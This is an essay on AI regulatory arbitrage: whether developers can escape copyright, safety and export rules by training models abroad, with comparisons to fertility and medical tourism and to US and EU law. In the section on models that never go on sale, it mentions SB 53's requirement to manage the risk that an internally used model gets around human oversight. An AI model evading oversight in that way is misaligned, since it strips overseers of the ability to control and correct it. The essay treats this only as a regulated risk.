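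Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of an older Ascend chip, in the low thousands, to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The Emiratis showed little interest, and one obvious reason was the quantity. An Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's speed, so replacing the chips in the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would take about 310,000 910Cs, more than half of what Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. The full gigawatt would take more than two and a half years of production at that rate, and Chinese companies want the same chips.

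Supporters of the deals argue both that the Gulf will otherwise turn to China and that Washington can set the terms. These arguments conflict, because the first assumes that Huawei can supply the Gulf and the second assumes that it cannot. In 2026 the second is closer to the truth, and the Americans could probably have asked for more, including conditions on what companies train in the Gulf. If Chinese factories catch up, Washington will have less leverage, and conditions written into agreements now would be harder to enforce.

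If Huawei could offer hundreds of thousands of good chips a year, the UAE could host a training run that the United States had forbidden and replace the Nvidia chips it lost. Washington's remaining leverage would be sanctions, its military protection of the UAE and its power over individual companies. The UAE would then depend on China, which also restricts exports when that serves its interests. A Gulf state that could get the two countries to compete for its business would have the most freedom, although they might agree to refuse a run that frightened them both.

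American developers would gain the least from a second chip supplier. Using Huawei's Ascend chips could still break American export rules, and OpenAI's managers live in California, where those rules can be enforced against them. A second supplier would matter more to a developer with no American staff, owners or bank accounts.

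## Which rules a move abroad would escape

A developer that moves training to Abu Dhabi or Johor, even with chips and a willing host, gains little if the rule it dislikes still applies there. Whether it does depends on what the rule attaches to. Lehdonvirta and colleagues separate three sources of power over AI: hosting data centers, being home to developers, as the United States is, and having a market that developers want, as the European Union does. Rules can also attach to equipment and to individual people.

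| The rule attaches to | AI example | Biomedical example | Does going abroad escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site | British copyright law on copying works for training | British licences for fertility clinics | Yes |
| The company | California's SB 53 | US ethics rules for federally funded research on people | No, while the company keeps its home business or the researchers keep their grant |
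| The equipment or material | US export controls on AI chips | British controls on exporting eggs, sperm and embryos | Only with permission or another supplier |
| The product | The EU AI Act | FDA approval of medicines | No, unless the seller gives up the market |
| The person | US limits on investing in Chinese AI | Italy's ban on surrogacy abroad | Not legally, but often in practice |

### Where Stability AI trained its model

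Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act makes it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and each licence covers particular premises. A clinic in Cyprus needs no British licence, so a British couple can go there for treatment the regulator would refuse at home. British copyright law similarly restricts copying only when it takes place in the UK.

Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, claiming that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the model. According to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims* by Bird & Bird, which defended Stability, Getty inferred that the copying had happened in Britain because the company was registered there and employed developers there. The training had run on cloud servers outside the country. Getty dropped the claim for lack of evidence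 of training in the UK, and a related database claim failed as well, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. No court has therefore decided whether the training would have been lawful in London.

Getty's remaining copyright argument was designed to cover work that moves abroad. British law has long let copyright owners act against imported pirate books and records. It treats an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have meant copying Getty's pictures. Mondaq explains that Getty did not argue that the finished model contained those pictures.

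In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, such as a model, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights had never stored copies of copyright works. According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, a company can therefore train abroad and bring the model to Britain without infringing copyright, as long as the weights don't contain the works. A week after the British judgment, however, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and therefore contained copies of them.

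Getty won one small part of its case because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with imitation Getty watermarks, which infringed its trademarks. Trademark law applies to what reaches customers in Britain, so it made no difference where Stability had trained the model.

The copyright ruling may not last. A High Court judge let Getty appeal, saying the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the second week of November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026). If Getty wins, a developer could infringe British copyright by importing a model even though nobody copied anything in Britain. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* notes that most generative models are trained outside the UK and reach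 its market later, so such a ruling would affect most of the industry.

A safety rule that covered only training runs within a country's borders would have the same weakness as the British training claim. Legislators could avoid that weakness by also banning the sale of any model whose training would have been illegal at home.

### The EU AI Act and the market

The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026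 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer gains nothing under these rules by training in Johor instead of Marseille. The Act also requires developers to have a policy for respecting European copyright law, and its preamble says this applies wherever the copying for training took place. A preamble guides judges but does not create duties on its own, so a European court may still have to decide how much of this it can enforce.

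The FDA uses the same method for medicines. A tablet made in India needs the agency's approval before anyone can sell it in the United States, and inspectors visit the Indian factory. Patients can get around the rule by taking the medicine in a country that allows it, and companies can do so by giving up American sales. A developer can likewise withdraw from Europe, though it would lose a market of about 450 million people.

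A market rule can also restrict how a product is made. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat, and they argued that California was regulating farms outside its borders. A state that banned the sale of models trained without certain safeguards could cite that case, although a court might treat a worldwide AI service differently from pork.

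### Laws on large developers

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with no condition on where the chips are. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. If OpenAI trained its next model entirely in Abu Dhabi, SB 53 would still apply, because the company has its headquarters and many of its customers in California. New York's law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and Illinois also has a law for large frontier developers.

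These laws would be a weak reason to move abroad even if moving let a developer escape them. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while renting the chips for even a modest frontier run costs $170 million. None of the three laws limits the size of a training run.

American ethics rules for research on people apply to a trial in Kenya if a university runs it with federal money. Preventive, the embryo-editing company, can avoid them because its money comes from private investors. AI developers are private companies too, but California regulates them because of the models they train, so turning down government money wouldn't exempt them.

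Governments can also regulate the company that runs the data center. International law lets a state make rules for its own companies abroad, and a 2018 American law already requires cloud providers to hand over data they control even if they store it in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-center projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, they operated 56% by value. For Chinese companies the overall figure was 5%, probably an underestimate because China publishes little.

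These figures are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, before the Gulf deals, and could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. They also used investment to estimate computing power. Even so, a US law requiring American operators to check what their customers train would probably cover much of the foreign capacity. To avoid it, a developer would have to use a non-American operator, such as Malaysia's YTL, and would still need chips that are subject to US export controls.

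### Controls on materials and on people

Britain controls the movement of eggs, sperm and embryos somewhat as the United States controls chips. Before Diane Blood's husband died in 1995, doctors took sperm from him while he was in a coma. He had not given the written consent that British law required, so she could not use the sperm in Britain, and the fertility regulator refused to let her export it to Belgium. In 1997 the Court of Appeal told the regulator to reconsider, because European law gave her a right to seek treatment in another member state. The regulator then allowed the export, and she had two sons after treatment in Brussels. The regulator could block her only because the sperm was in Britain and she could not get it anywhere else, whereas most fertility patients can find what they need abroad.

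Laws that still apply to people when they go abroad are, on paper, the hardest to escape. Under Italy's 2024 law, a couple who arrange surrogacy in another country risk up to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. In practice, a foreign clinic often holds the evidence and has no reason to help prosecutors.

The nearest AI equivalents are the US Treasury rules that have, since January 2025, barred Americans, wherever they live, from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The rules apply even if the company trains the model in Malaysia. No country has passed a similar rule forbidding its citizens to work on an unlicensed training run anywhere in the world, but a government could. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than a surrogacy ban, because hundreds of people work on a frontier model and many of them want to go home.

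### Models that never go on sale

The EU AI Act has a gap where a company trains a model abroad and keeps it in-house. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places one on the market. Its preamble says a company's own model does not count as placed on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The preamble gives no exact test for when internal work becomes essential to a product.

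This gap affects ordinary developers as well as evasive ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. A company may now have good reason to keep its best model private for longer. It could use the model to write software, search for weaknesses in computer systems, or help design the next model, and sell only the results. If someone stole the model, or it did something harmful during internal use, Europeans could be harmed even though the company had never sold it in Europe.

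American state law already covers some of this. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Each developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest developers. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

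California can enforce SB 53 because the companies are there. If a developer with no American or European office trained a model in a Gulf state and used it only there, the developer would escape both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. The country that supplied its chips would have the most influence over the developer.

### Patients have to travel, models do not

A patient must be in the same place as the doctor for an embryo transfer. Couples who go abroad to evade a ban have to pay for flights and take time off work, which limits how many do it. An AI developer has to move only its training, because the finished model can serve millions of people in the home state from a data center anywhere, without any of them traveling. One permissive country could therefore supply models to the whole world, though no single country could meet the world's demand for surrogacy.

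The home state keeps some power over a model served from abroad, because the developer has to keep answering requests and the state can order it to stop, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. Governments can also put pressure on local payment companies and app stores. With banned medicine, the state can do almost nothing about the treatment after a child comes home. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the state's power over the model mostly disappears too, because anyone with enough chips can run a copy.

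Some medicine can be provided from abroad. Aid Access, founded by a Dutch doctor, has helped Americans get abortion pills by post since 2018. The FDA ordered it to stop in 2019, but it continued. Pills sent by post are harder to control than surgery abroad, and an AI model used over the internet is harder still, unless its owner has something to lose in the country that wants to block it.

### Whether Washington would use its chip controls for safety

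American chip controls can apply to foreign data centers, so they are the tool most likely to cover a developer that no other rule does. So far the United States has used them mainly against China. Whether the November 2026 rule requires a licence depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. A French company could rent 100,000 H100s in Norway and train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the rule would not require a licence. But ByteDance's supplier would need a licence for ByteDance to train a harmless translation model on 1,000 H100s, because the limit for Chinese companies is about 758.

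The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks about training only to find out who it is for. Its rule does not depend on whether a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as limiting China's ability to train its best models on American chips.

BIS could adapt much of this for safety. It has already attached security and reporting conditions to the chips it let G42 and Humain buy. It could add a condition that forbids training a model above a certain size without outside testing, and try to extend it to chips already installed abroad, as the November rule does. But suppliers, who already have to ask who owns a data center's customers, would also have to find out how large each training run was and what tests the model had passed.

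The main obstacle to binding US rules on AI is that the current administration doesn't want them. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Three days later he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any global regulation that might hold AI back, though he admitted that it had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

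The administration has also been willing to relax the controls for trade. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. A government willing to approve those sales to a rival is unlikely to refuse the chips to a friendly country because of a developer's safety testing.

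### If the permissive state is the United States

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and no federal law that restricts the size or purpose of a training run, so developers already there don't need to move abroad for chips or to avoid a federal limit on training. Similarly, when clinics offering unproven stem-cell treatments opened across the United States, many patients no longer had to go abroad. The United States is also the more permissive side in Britain's copyright dispute, since American developers can train at home under fair use and then offer their models to British users.

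The federal government has also opposed states that wanted more rules. Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required developers training models above 10^26 FLOP to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

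Calling the United States a haven would still overstate the case, because no other large economy caps the size of training runs either. China reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public, and the EU regulates models on its market, but both leave developers free to train very large ones. Moving a training run abroad would not help a developer escape a ban until some country forbids a run that another would allow. The medical comparison describes what might happen after a country imposes a strict rule, and the United States, which is best placed to impose one, currently refuses to.

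The refusal is not unanimous. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the objections of the trade association CCIA. The administration's attempts to override state laws rest on an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a law passed by Congress. Laws in California, New York and Illinois also apply to the companies that matter most, although they mainly require disclosure.

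Congress may soon go further. In the November elections Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of 100 in the Senate, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choices. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Some Republicans have shown interest, and one co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. Any bill that passes will probably look more like SB 53 than a cap on training.

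The developers themselves have asked for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also accept the evaluators. Three days before the essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. A company that wants a rule to bind its rivals has less reason to move abroad to escape it. But these statements, like the threats to leave, are easy to make, and the companies have not had to accept a law that stops a training run they want. The industry is also divided. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate in December that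 conflicting state laws could lead some services to withdraw from states.

Talks between the United States and China are the best hope of a limit that a developer could not avoid by moving. Together the two countries have more than 80% of the world's AI computing power, and the United States controls most of the chips elsewhere. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in November Xi urged Trump to cooperate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these steps limits training,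 and the military promise would be hard to check. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

American policy could also change quickly. BIS released its November rule 18 days after the *New York Times* reported on Megaspeed's former head, though lawyers had long expected a rule like it. An accident traced to a model trained abroad might persuade a president to add safety conditions to chip exports just as fast. The next president could remove them, as Trump did with the Diffusion Rule.
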